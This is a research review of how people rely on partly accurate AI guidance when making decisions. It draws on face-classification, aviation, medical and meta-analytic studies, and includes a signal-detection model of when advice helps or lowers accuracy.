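# Attitudes toward AI, partly accurate AI guidance, and independent human judgement

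## The question and how it is studied

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether faces were real or synthetic while showing them guidance that was right half the time. Among those told that the guidance was an AI's prediction, people with more favourable attitudes toward AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones.

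The experiment is a small model of a common situation in which software suggests answers but a person still has to decide. For example, fingerprint examiners get ranked lists of candidate matches from software, and office workers get forecasts and recommendations from AI tools. AI guidance here means a suggested answer, presented as coming from an AI system, that the person may follow or reject. Its accuracy, q, is the share of cases in which it is right. Guidance is partly accurate whenever q is below 1, which is true of nearly all guidance in practice.

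It is tempting to read the face result as a chain: liking AI makes people lean on it, and leaning on bad guidance costs them accuracy. That reading packs together three claims:

1. Partly accurate guidance lowers average performance, compared with doing the same task without guidance.
2. A person's attitude toward AI predicts whether that person loses by having the guidance.
3. A favourable attitude causes the loss, so that changing the attitude would change the score.

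Whether guidance changes the average score is a separate question from whether its effect depends on attitude. Suppose guidance lowers enthusiasts' scores by five percentage points and raises sceptics' by five. The average does not change, but attitude predicts whose scores fall. Guidance might instead lower everyone's score by five points, whatever they think of AI. Finding that enthusiasts score low while guidance is on the screen does not show that guidance is responsible, since the same people might score low without it.

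Causation is harder still to establish. Schepman and Rodway (2023), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, found that introverts, younger people and people with more computer expertise viewed AI more favourably. Any of these traits might affect how someone judges faces, independently of their opinion of AI. The cleanest test would randomly assign people to interventions that shift their attitudes and then compare their scores.

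### Measuring attitudes and trust

An attitude toward AI is a general evaluation of AI as good or bad, not tied to any one system. Pearson and colleagues measured it with the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS). *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2020) introduced the scale and described its first test. The scale's instructions define AI broadly, as "devices that can perform tasks that would usually require human intelligence". Respondents rate 20 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

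Twelve statements form the positive subscale, which covers usefulness and enthusiasm, with items such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" and "I would like to use Artificial Intelligence in my own job". The other eight form the negative subscale, which covers worries, with items such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" and "Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people". Positive items score from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Negative items are scored in reverse, so someone who strongly agrees that AI is sinister gets a 1. A high score on the negative subscale therefore means few misgivings, although its name may suggest the opposite.

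Not every study follows the convention. Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, left the negative items unreversed, so a high negative score in their results means many misgivings. Two papers can therefore report correlations with opposite signs even when their findings agree.

The two subscales measure related but separate attitudes. In two British samples of about 300 people each, Schepman and Rodway found correlations between them of 0.40 and 0.48, and a model with a single attitude fitted the answers clearly worse than a model with two. They advise against averaging all 20 items into one score. Their respondents averaged about 3.6 on the positive subscale and 3.1 on the negative one, where 3 is neutral, so they were fairly keen on the benefits and undecided about the dangers. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation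 of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, tested a ten-item version on a representative British sample, and it keeps the same two subscales. "People with favourable attitudes" can therefore mean people who expect a lot from AI or people who worry little about it. In the face experiment, the link with performance appeared on the negative subscale, so "favourable" there means less worried.

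Trust in AI is the belief that AI can be relied on. The most widely used questionnaire for it, the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, measures trust in a particular system rather than in AI generally, with items such as "The system is deceptive" and "I can trust the system". McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) examined the scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In one of their tests, participants read about a virtual assistant that had previously helped them choose a phone plan. Trust averaged 5.03 on a seven-point scale when the plan had worked out well, and 3.38 when it had come with poor reception and too little data. A general attitude toward AI would be unlikely to change that much because of one bad phone plan.

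Still, attitude and trust overlap. The GAAIS item "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors" is close to a trust item, and Schepman and Rodway kept it partly for that reason, although it was only weakly related to the rest of its subscale. In a sample of 103 people, Fabio and colleagues found that trust in AI correlated at 0.64 with positive attitudes and at −0.36 with negative attitudes (not reverse-scored). Attitude and trust are therefore related, but not closely enough to use one in place of the other.

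A general propensity to trust is a separate concept, a disposition that people bring to any new acquaintance. Researchers measure it with items such as "My tendency to trust others is high". McGrath and colleagues mostly did not find that people who trust other people more also trust AI more. In their first study, propensity to trust humans correlated at between 0.02 and 0.15 with trust in the AI system described, and none of those correlations was statistically significant. A separate scale for propensity to trust machines correlated more strongly with trust in the system, but consistently only when the system had performed well (0.41 to 0.67). Pearson and colleagues measured attitude toward AI and propensity to trust humans, but not trust in the guidance itself.

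All of these are self-reports. In the tests by McGrath and colleagues, trust scores strongly predicted whether participants said they would follow the system's recommendation, but nobody had to follow one. Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026), in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, point out that a person may know that AI makes errors and still miss the error in a concrete recommendation. Researchers therefore need to give people a task to see whether they catch such errors.

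### The standard experiment

In the usual design, a participant sees a case (a face, a medical image, a business problem) and a suggestion about it, then gives an answer. The researcher knows the correct answer and often writes the suggestions, so they can set q exactly and show the same case with right guidance to some participants and wrong guidance to others. If they didn't vary the guidance within each case, wrong guidance might occur mostly on the harder cases, as it tends to with a real system.

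Studies differ in when the AI's suggestion appears. Some show it together with the case, as the face experiment did. Others use a judgement-first order, in which participants record an answer, see the suggestion, and then may revise their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Twenty used the judgement-first order and four showed the suggestion at once, with some papers using both. Seven of the 22 simulated the AI, and 20 relied on lay participants, often doing tasks outside their expertise. That limits how far the results apply to, say, radiologists.

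Over-reliance means following guidance when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The table sorts 100 two-option cases, with guidance that is right in half of them. The counts are for a hypothetical participant who never looks at the guidance and is right 70% of the time.

| | Guidance right (50 cases) | Guidance wrong (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agrees with guidance | 35, correct | 15, over-reliance |
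| Answer differs from guidance | 15, under-reliance | 35, correct |

Each rate is a percentage of the cases in its own column, so this person has over-reliance and under-reliance rates of 30% each without having relied on the advice. In a two-option task, any mistake the person makes independently on a wrongly advised case matches the advice and counts as over-reliance. An over-reliance rate is therefore hard to interpret alone.

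Recording each person's answer before they see the advice helps with this. Half the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed looked at more than the final answer, and ten used a stricter method, which Raees and Papangelis credit to Schemmer and colleagues, that counts only cases where the person's first answer and the advice disagree. It measures how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. The participant in the table would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, which is a much better description of someone who ignores guidance than two rates of 30%.

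But first answers cannot fully replace a no-guidance control, a group that does the same task at the same time without guidance. People who know that a suggestion is coming may look less carefully before first answering. If so, their first answers are already worse than they would be without guidance, and comparing first and final answers leaves out this harm, while comparing with a control group includes it. Suppose people without guidance get 30% of a set of faces wrong, and people who see wrong guidance on the same faces get 45% wrong. If participants were assigned at random, the 15-point difference estimates the effect of the wrong guidance. Pearson and colleagues had no control group and used an average from an earlier study instead.

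In an aviation experiment led by the psychologist Linda Skitka, a control group let researchers identify both a benefit and a harm of an automated aid, neither of which they could have established from the aided group alone. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with the aid. *Automation*, a NASA report on this research, states that on events where the aid made no error, students with the aid responded correctly 88.67% of the time, compared with 83.68% for students without it. But aided students also missed events that the aid failed to flag. Comparing them with unaided students on identical events showed that the aid's presence was responsible, since general inattention would have affected both groups.

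The same research programme gave the field the term "automation bias". The term was in use by 1996, when *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) discussed countermeasures for flight crews whose computers had begun to diagnose faults and recommend decisions as well as fly the aircraft. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues), a study of pilots in simulated flights, defined it as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Omission errors occur when the operator fails to act because the aid raised no alarm, and commission errors occur when the operator follows the aid's wrong advice. Later writers often use the term more loosely. Pearson and colleagues, for example, mean a tendency to favour a technological recommendation over one's own judgement. The older definition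 also requires that the error happened because the person stopped looking, which a count of over-reliance cannot show by itself.

### Discriminability and criterion

Percent correct mixes two things that guidance might affect separately: how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, and how inclined the person is to give one answer over the other. Signal detection theory separates them. Take the task of spotting synthetic faces. The hit rate H is the share of synthetic faces that the person calls synthetic, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of real faces that the person calls synthetic. Then

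d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. Discriminability, d′, is zero when the person says "synthetic" equally often to both kinds of face, and it grows as the two rates separate. The criterion, c, is zero when neither answer is favoured, and here it is positive when the person is reluctant to say "synthetic".

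Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, each judge 100 synthetic and 100 real faces. Ana calls 70 of the synthetic faces and 30 of the real ones synthetic. Her d′ is 0.524 + 0.524, or about 1.05, and her c is 0. Ben is more reluctant to call a face synthetic, and does so for 50 of the synthetic faces and only 15 of the real ones. His d′ is 1.04, practically the same as Ana's, but his c is 0.52. Ana gets 70% right and Ben 67.5%. Ben can tell the faces apart as well as Ana can, but he gets fewer right because he is biased toward answering "real".

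Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, the formula fails for a participant with no false alarms. Fabio and colleagues, who had only five trials of each kind per condition, used the common correction of adding 0.5 to each response count and 1 to each total.

The formulas work for any two categories, so interpreting a d′ requires knowing which two were used. In Fabio and colleagues' study, participants judged ready-made answers to trick arithmetic problems. A hit was accepting a right answer, and a false alarm was accepting a wrong one. Average d′ was about −0.08 for answers labelled as ChatGPT's and −0.07 for answers labelled as a computer's, so people accepted wrong answers about as readily as right ones. In that setup, c measures readiness to accept any answer, right or wrong. Pearson and colleagues also sorted responses by whether the guidance was right, rather than by whether the face was real,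 although they describe the resulting d′ as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones.

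## When partly accurate guidance lowers a user's score

In a two-option task, guidance that is right half the time carries no information about the answer. Someone who copies every suggestion will score 50%, however skilled they are, while someone who ignores the guidance will score the same as they would alone. Most people fall somewhere in between, and how guidance affects their score depends on how well they would do alone, how accurate the guidance is and how heavily they rely on it. The simple model below uses signal detection theory to estimate this effect. It was calculated for this reference and is not a published result.

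### A model of leaning on guidance

Suppose a person sorts faces into synthetic and real, and half of them are synthetic. Each face gives the person some evidence, a single number that is higher the more synthetic the face looks. The evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +d/2 for synthetic faces and −d/2 for real ones. The distance between the two means, d, is the person's discriminability. Without guidance, the person answers "synthetic" whenever the evidence is above zero. The chance of a correct answer is then Φ(d/2), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given value (the reverse of z). A person with d = 0.88 gets Φ(0.44), or 67%, of the faces right.

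Now a suggestion appears beside each face. The person adds a fixed amount β to the evidence when the suggestion is "synthetic", subtracts β when it is "real", and then answers as before. A right suggestion pushes them toward the correct answer, so they get Φ(d/2 + β) of those faces right. A wrong suggestion pushes them away from it, and they get Φ(d/2 − β) right. The overall score weights the two by how often each occurs:

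score = q × Φ(d/2 + β) + (1 − q) × Φ(d/2 − β)

With β = 0.27, the person gets 76.1% of the faces correct when the guidance is right and 56.7% when it is wrong. If the guidance is right half the time, the average is 66.4%, so a gap of 19 percentage points between the two cases accompanies an overall loss of only 0.6 points. With β = 1, the two figures are 92.5% and 28.8%, and the average drops to 60.6%.

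The table gives the scores of this same person, who gets 67% right alone, at several levels of guidance accuracy.

| Weight on guidance | q = 50% | q = 60% | q = 70% | q = 90% | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | – |
| Light (β = 0.27) | 66.4% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 74.2% | 53% |
| Heavy (β = 1) | 60.6% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 86.1% | 60% |
| Copies every suggestion | 50.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 67% |

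The last column is the guidance accuracy at which the person does exactly as well with guidance as without it. If G is the gain in accuracy on a rightly advised case and L is the loss on a wrongly advised one, break-even comes at

q = L / (G + L)

In the model, G is Φ(d/2 + β) − Φ(d/2), and L is Φ(d/2) − Φ(d/2 − β). For anyone who does better than chance, L is larger than G, because a person who is mostly right has more to lose than to gain. The break-even point is therefore above 50%. It rises with the weight the person gives the guidance, but reaches the person's own score only when they copy every suggestion. So guidance can help a user who is more accurate than it is. For example, suggestions that are right 60% of the time raise this user's score from 67% to 68.4% if the user gives them little weight, although copying them all would lower it to 60%.

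Giving worthless guidance a small weight lowers the score only slightly, because it changes the answer only when the evidence is close to zero, on faces where the person was nearly guessing anyway. A large weight also overrides clear evidence. While the weight is small, the loss at q = 50% is roughly proportional to the square of the weight, so doubling β from 0.27 to 0.54 raises the loss from 0.6 points to 2.2.

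The model also gives the best weight for any level of accuracy. Raising β slightly changes only the answers that were on the borderline. At the best weight, the borderline cases won through right suggestions balance those lost through wrong ones, which happens when q × φ(d/2 + β) = (1 − q) × φ(d/2 − β), where φ is the height of the normal curve. Solving for β gives

best β = ln(q / (1 − q)) / d

This is zero at q = 50%. At q = 70% it is 0.96 for the person in the table, who then scores 73.4%, higher than both their own 67% and the guidance's 70%. At q = 90% it is about 2.5, which means copying nearly everything. A more skilled person has a larger d and should rely less on the same guidance.

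Suppose enthusiasts and sceptics are equally good at the task (d = 0.88), but enthusiasts lean on the guidance with a weight of 0.5 and sceptics with a weight of 0.1. When the guidance is right half the time, enthusiasts score 65.1% and sceptics 66.9%. When it is right 90% of the time, enthusiasts score 79.1% and sceptics 69.8%. Leaning more heavily on the guidance lowers the score by less than two points in the first case and raises it by more than nine in the second. In an experiment with half-right guidance, leaning on it can only lower scores, so a finding that enthusiasts do worse there would not show that they do worse with AI in general.

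The model assumes that d is fixed, but people may look less carefully when a suggestion is available. If that lowered d from 0.88 to 0.60, the score would fall to 62% even if users gave the guidance no weight, a much bigger loss than giving it a little weight causes. The model also gives every suggestion the same weight, but real users may notice that some suggestions look wrong. Finally, it assumes that the two possible answers are equally common.

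With more answers to choose from, guidance can break even at an accuracy well below 50%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people on hard questions about which GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, had low confidence. Many were open-ended or had several options. People alone got 28.4% right and the model alone 37.7%. People who saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, got 38.3%. The model's top answer was usually wrong, but the guidance helped because people were wrong even more often on their own. Most of the gain came on questions the model got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, the change of 5.3 points was not statistically significant.

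### Skitka's flight simulator

In the flight-simulator experiment described earlier, students with the automated aid scored higher over the whole session than students without it, but lower on the events where the aid erred. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) wrote in *Does automation bias decision-making?* that the students without the aid "out-performed" those with it, which is true of those events but not of the whole session.

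The simulator presented 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. It gave no alert for six, and for another six it gave students an instruction that contradicted their instruments. Students knew that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate. The figures below come from *Automation*.

| Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
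|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All (100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

*Automation* describes the totals in the bottom row as covering only events on which the aid made no error, but adding up the aided students' scores confirms that they cover all 100 events. (The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other rows from the unaided total.) Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of its wrong instructions. These losses came to about six events per student, but students with the aid got about eleven more of the other events right, for a net gain of five.

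The break-even formula gives a rough estimate of how accurate the aid had to be to avoid doing harm. The gain was about 0.13 correct responses per rightly advised event, and the loss was about 0.52 per wrongly advised one. If those rates had stayed the same, the aid would have needed to be right about 80% of the time. This high threshold fits the model, since students were already right 84% of the time without the aid and those who had it relied on it heavily. The estimate is probably somewhat too high because, when the aid was silent, any response counted as noticing the event, even an incorrect one. This made those events easy for unaided students and increased the measured loss.

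The students relied heavily on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they estimated that 82% of its instructions were appropriate, when the true figure was 94%. Among the aided students, those who believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate also followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59). But they gave their opinions after the task, so using the aid may have shaped this belief.

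### The 70% threshold

A common rule of thumb in automation research is that an aid less than about 70% reliable does more harm than good. The figure comes from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon, which Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe in *Separation Management*. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability. They fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

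The threshold concerns overall performance, not just the cases in which the aid was wrong, so it bears directly on whether imperfect guidance lowers a user's score. But its exact value is uncertain. While evaluating a tool that warns US air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft, Rein and colleagues redid the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They used the size of each effect in standard deviations instead of scoring its significance. Their fitted line crossed zero, the point at which the aid neither helped nor hurt, at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained about a quarter of the variation in effects.

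Few of the studies found harm. Of the 16 that Wickens and Dixon used, only five had a condition in which an aid significantly worsened performance. In the later analysis, every negative effect came from two studies by the same research group, using similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two, the data would contain no crossover. Because Skitka's 1999 experiment was incompletely reported, they had to estimate its effect, which they entered as exactly zero. Elsewhere, the same experiment has been recorded both as a loss and as a gain.

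Aids of similar reliability had very different effects. In one flight simulation, an aid that was right 60% of the time and raised many false alarms worsened performance by more than two standard deviations. In a visual search task, an aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations. The students in the flight simulation had to do other tasks at the same time, while the searchers had only one task.

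The model also suggests that there is no single threshold, because the accuracy at which an aid neither helps nor hurts depends on the user's own skill and how much weight they give the aid. If that break-even point is 70% on a balanced two-option task, the model implies that people would score at least 70% alone, unless the aid also makes them less careful. A novice who scores 55% alone would gain from an aid that is right 60% of the time, even by copying it. An expert who scores 95% alone could do worse by relying heavily on an aid that is right 80% of the time.

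### Losses on wrongly advised cases

Most recent experiments report how well people perform when the AI is wrong. The model and the simulator both show that AI guidance can greatly lower people's scores on those cases and still raise their scores overall.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports a face-matching experiment in which partly accurate guidance lowered users' scores. The 94 participants, recruited through universities, judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Facenet, a real face-recognition model, made correct predictions for about 93% of the 192 pairs. As a control, each participant judged a quarter of the pairs without seeing predictions. For the other three quarters, the predictions came with a stated accuracy of 95%, 70% or "unknown", though the same model produced all of them.

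Overall, people did better with predictions than without. In Kokje and colleagues' statistical model, a typical participant had about a 92% chance of answering correctly on a typical pair without a prediction, and a 93% to 94% chance with one. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gain was significant for the 95% and "unknown" labels but not quite significant for the 70% label (p = 0.056).

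Scores were 19.3 points lower on pairs with wrong predictions than on pairs with right ones, and also lower than in the control condition, so the loss was confined to wrongly advised pairs. The wrong advice may not explain all of that loss. The wrong predictions were the algorithm's own errors on just 14 pairs, and people may find those pairs harder too.

Two other experiments by the same team had no control condition, so they cannot show whether predictions helped overall. In one, which varied how often the photographs showed different men, people again did worse when the prediction was wrong. In the other, people scored 29.2 points higher when the prediction was right than when it was wrong. Adding a similarity percentage to the prediction raised the average score by about one point, but it helped only when the prediction was right.

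*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026), a reanalysis of five public datasets, reports larger losses. Two of the datasets used the judgement-first order and included 24 cases, five with misleading advice. In the first, 244 lay participants judged art. Their accuracy on the misleading cases fell from 51.2% in their first answers to 34.0% in their final answers, a loss of 17 points. In the second, 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years of experience in dermatology judged skin conditions. Their accuracy on the misleading cases fell from 51.0% to 43.9%, a loss of 7 points. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that expertise caused the dermatology group's smaller loss.

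Both losses are on wrong-guidance cases only. Liu gives no net score, but the published figures allow a rough check. In art, a 17-point loss on five cases means 0.86 fewer correct answers per person, which a gain of 4.5 points on the other 19 cases would cancel. When participants started out wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer about 31% of the time, so they would have gained overall if they had started out wrong on more than about 15% of the cases with correct advice. In dermatology, where participants switched only 10% of the time, that threshold is about 19%. Both groups started out wrong on nearly half of the misleading cases, so an overall gain seems likely unless the cases with correct advice were much easier.

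The art participants who kept more of their accuracy on the misleading cases tended to do worse on the 19 cases with correct advice (a correlation of −0.42). The model predicts this pattern if people differ mainly in how much weight they give to all suggestions, rather than in how well they can tell good suggestions from bad.

Misleading advice doesn't always lower accuracy much. In a third dataset, 258 people planned trips, and their accuracy on misleading cases fell from 47.3% before the advice to 45.7% after it. Most of the people who ended up wrong had been wrong before they saw the advice, so the final failure rate of over 50% could make the AI seem more harmful than it was.

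Some reported losses in medicine are much bigger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Here too, the figures measure the effect of wrong suggestions, not the radiologists' overall performance.

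Language models can mislead physicians as well. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer and then gave a second diagnosis. When the model's response was biased, their second answers often failed to improve or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900, so the study supports the direction of the effect but not any particular size. The finding applies only to biased responses.

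*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI. Only 13 separated cases with right advice from cases with wrong advice, and those often found that wrong advice lowered diagnostic performance. The review also cites a study by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to a chatbot diagnosed no better than physicians without it, although the chatbot alone did better than the physicians. In the model's terms, the physicians with access seem to have put too little weight on good guidance.

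### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The first comparison shows whether guidance lowers a user's score, and on average it didn't. The second matters to someone deciding whether a person, a machine or both should do a job. A physician who goes from 60% to 70% by using an AI that scores 80% has gained from the guidance, even though the AI alone would have done better.

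The results depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, people using it gained 0.74 over working alone but fell 0.54 short of the AI. The model produces the same pattern when people give good guidance too little weight. At q = 90%, the person in the table scores 86.1% with a weight of 1, which is far above the 67% they score alone but below the 90% they would get by copying the guidance.

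In the experiments where people alone did better than the AI alone, people working with the AI outperformed people working alone by 0.46. On average, then, people benefited from guidance less accurate than their own judgement, which is possible in the model if they rely on it lightly enough.

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the help of an AI that was right 73% of the time. The model can't account for a gain this large, because the best fixed weight would have brought people only to about 84% if the task had had two options. They probably trusted the AI selectively, and the experiment helped some of them do this by describing how accurate the AI was on particular types of picture. When people used an equally accurate AI to detect fake hotel reviews, their accuracy rose from 55% to 69%,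 but they would have done better to copy the AI.

The same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies, extract the data and keep the analysis up to date. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included how the AI performed alone, so the second figure is based on far less evidence than the first.

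In the update, people with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was stronger than the person, but not when the person was stronger. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that people gain even from weaker AI. The two analyses cover different tasks, systems and participants, and neither can show which difference explains the discrepancy.

The new figures warrant some caution because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Small studies with large gains may also have inflated the average benefit, since the results show some of the asymmetry such studies would produce.

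Neither analysis specifically tests guidance that is right half the time. Both compare experiments by whether the person or the AI was better, not by q. The 2026 analysis also excludes experiments with simulated AI, in which researchers can most easily set the accuracy at 50%. The averages are good evidence that AI guidance, as researchers usually study it, doesn't lower people's scores, but they don't show what happens when the guidance is only 50% accurate.

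### Do people lean less on worse guidance?

People rely less on guidance when it is less accurate, at least to some extent. Half-right guidance would be harmless if they gave guidance no weight once it became worthless. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined earlier experiments on automated alarms and found that people more often followed an alarm without checking it when a larger share of the system's alarms were true, and cross-checked more when the system performed worse.

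People need experience to adjust how much they rely on AI guidance, and its past success can make that harder. In a face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann that Kokje and colleagues describe, people who had just completed a round with feedback in which every prediction was right relied more on the AI and then made more errors when it was wrong. Even participants told to disregard the predictions scored higher when the predictions were right, which suggests that they still took them into account.

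One dataset that Liu reanalysed shows what can happen when guidance suddenly gets worse. In each of 30 trials, 100 people chose a chess move without advice, then could revise it after seeing an AI's suggestion. For one group, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after trial 20. In the ten trials before the drop, 69.6% of the group's final choices were good moves. In the five trials after it, 20.8% were, about what they would have got by copying every suggestion. The share rose to 32.8% over the last five trials.

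This fall is in the overall score, which covers both right and wrong advice, unlike the losses in art and dermatology. It doesn't measure harm relative to having no AI, because the earlier score already included the benefit of good advice. The group's first choices, made before seeing the advice, showed no comparable drop, so the decline came from how people used the AI rather than from harder positions or fading skill. Participants had begun to adapt by the end, but ten trials were not enough for most of them. Of the 48 participants whose earlier scores were high enough for a meaningful comparison, only 8% regained at least 90% of their previous level.

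## The face experiment: what it found and what its measures mean

Pearson and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. After exclusions, mostly for failed attention checks or unsuitable devices, 295 people remained. Everyone received £5, however well they did.

Each participant judged 80 faces in random order: 40 photographs of real people and 40 images from StyleGAN2, an image-generating system. For each face they answered "real" or "synthetic" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each face appeared on a card with a suggestion, which the card attributed to people for one group and to AI for the other. According to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, the human version began "based on the predictions of 100 humans with expertise in facial recognition", and the AI version began "based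 on an algorithm trained to classify real and synthetic faces".

The researchers made up both kinds of suggestion. Participants did not know that, in each group, the suggestions were correct for 20 of the real faces and 20 of the synthetic ones. Each group had two sets of cards, and faces with correct guidance in one set had incorrect guidance in the other, which kept difficulty balanced.

Participants saw examples and practised on three faces with feedback before they began. After the last face, they filled in the GAAIS attitude scale and a questionnaire on trust in other people, and reported how much they had used the guidance.

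### Accuracy by source and by reported use

The table gives average results for the two groups, and then for all participants according to how they described their use of the guidance.

| | Agreed with right guidance (of 40) | Agreed with wrong guidance (of 40) | Total agreement (of 80) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI guidance | 30.5 | 17.9 | 48.4 | 66% |
| Human guidance | 30.2 | 16.7 | 46.9 | 67% |
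| "Always used" | 29.6 | 20.1 | 49.7 | 62% |
| "Sometimes used" | 30.8 | 17.1 | 47.9 | 67% |
| "Did not use" | 29.6 | 14.0 | 43.5 | 70% |

The source of the guidance made no reliable difference to accuracy (p = 0.32) or to how often people agreed with the suggestions (p = 0.37). This does not show that people treat AI and human advice alike in general, because the human label referred to a hundred experts and the AI label to a single algorithm. The comparison could have missed a preference for AI over an ordinary adviser.

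Someone who ignores the cards agrees with the right ones when they judge the face correctly and with the wrong ones when they misjudge it, which averages 40 agreements out of 80 whatever the person's skill. Total agreement above 40 is therefore an estimate of how many answers the guidance changed, which was about eight per person in the AI group and seven in the human group. People who said they had not used the guidance still agreed with it 43.5 times on average, nearly six standard errors above 40, so it probably influenced some of them without their noticing.

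People who said they always used the guidance agreed with it an average of 49.7 times out of 80. Pearson and colleagues conclude that some of them misremembered, because people who always followed the guidance would have agreed with it all 80 times. But they had chosen the survey option that they "always used it to help them decide", which also describes someone who considered every suggestion and rejected many.

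People who always used the guidance were eight points less accurate than those who did not use it, and this gap seems to come from reading the faces less well much more than from relying on the guidance. Both groups agreed with right guidance equally often, 29.6 times out of 40, so the whole gap comes from faces where the guidance was wrong. If the "always" group had read the faces just as well and only relied more on the guidance, they would have agreed with right guidance more often too. Fitting the model of weight and evidence to these averages suggests that the "always" group would have scored about 62% with no guidance, and the "did not use" group about 70%. On that estimate, heavier reliance accounts for roughly half a point of the gap. The "always" group may have read the faces less well because people who find such faces hard turn to guidance more, or because people who turn to guidance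 look less closely.

### The missing control group

Pearson and colleagues had no control group. Instead, they compared their participants' overall accuracy of 66% with a baseline of 67% from an earlier study of the same images, and found no significant difference (p = 0.20). Taken at face value, this means that guidance that was right half the time did almost no harm.

Pearson and colleagues do not explain the 67% baseline in their main text, and it matches none of the accuracy figures from the earlier study. *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) reports that people in that study classified 48.2% of faces correctly, and that a second sample, given training and feedback, classified 59.0% correctly. Those averages cover all 800 faces in the set. Pearson and colleagues used only faces that between 64% and 84% of earlier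 participants had classified correctly, so that the task would be hard but possible. Their table of the chosen faces gives an average earlier accuracy of 71% for both real and synthetic faces.

A difference of a few points in the baseline changes the conclusion. Participants scored less than one point below a baseline of 67%, but almost five points below one of 71%. The larger gap is about eight standard errors, far beyond chance, so with the 71% baseline the same data would show that half-right guidance clearly lowers performance.

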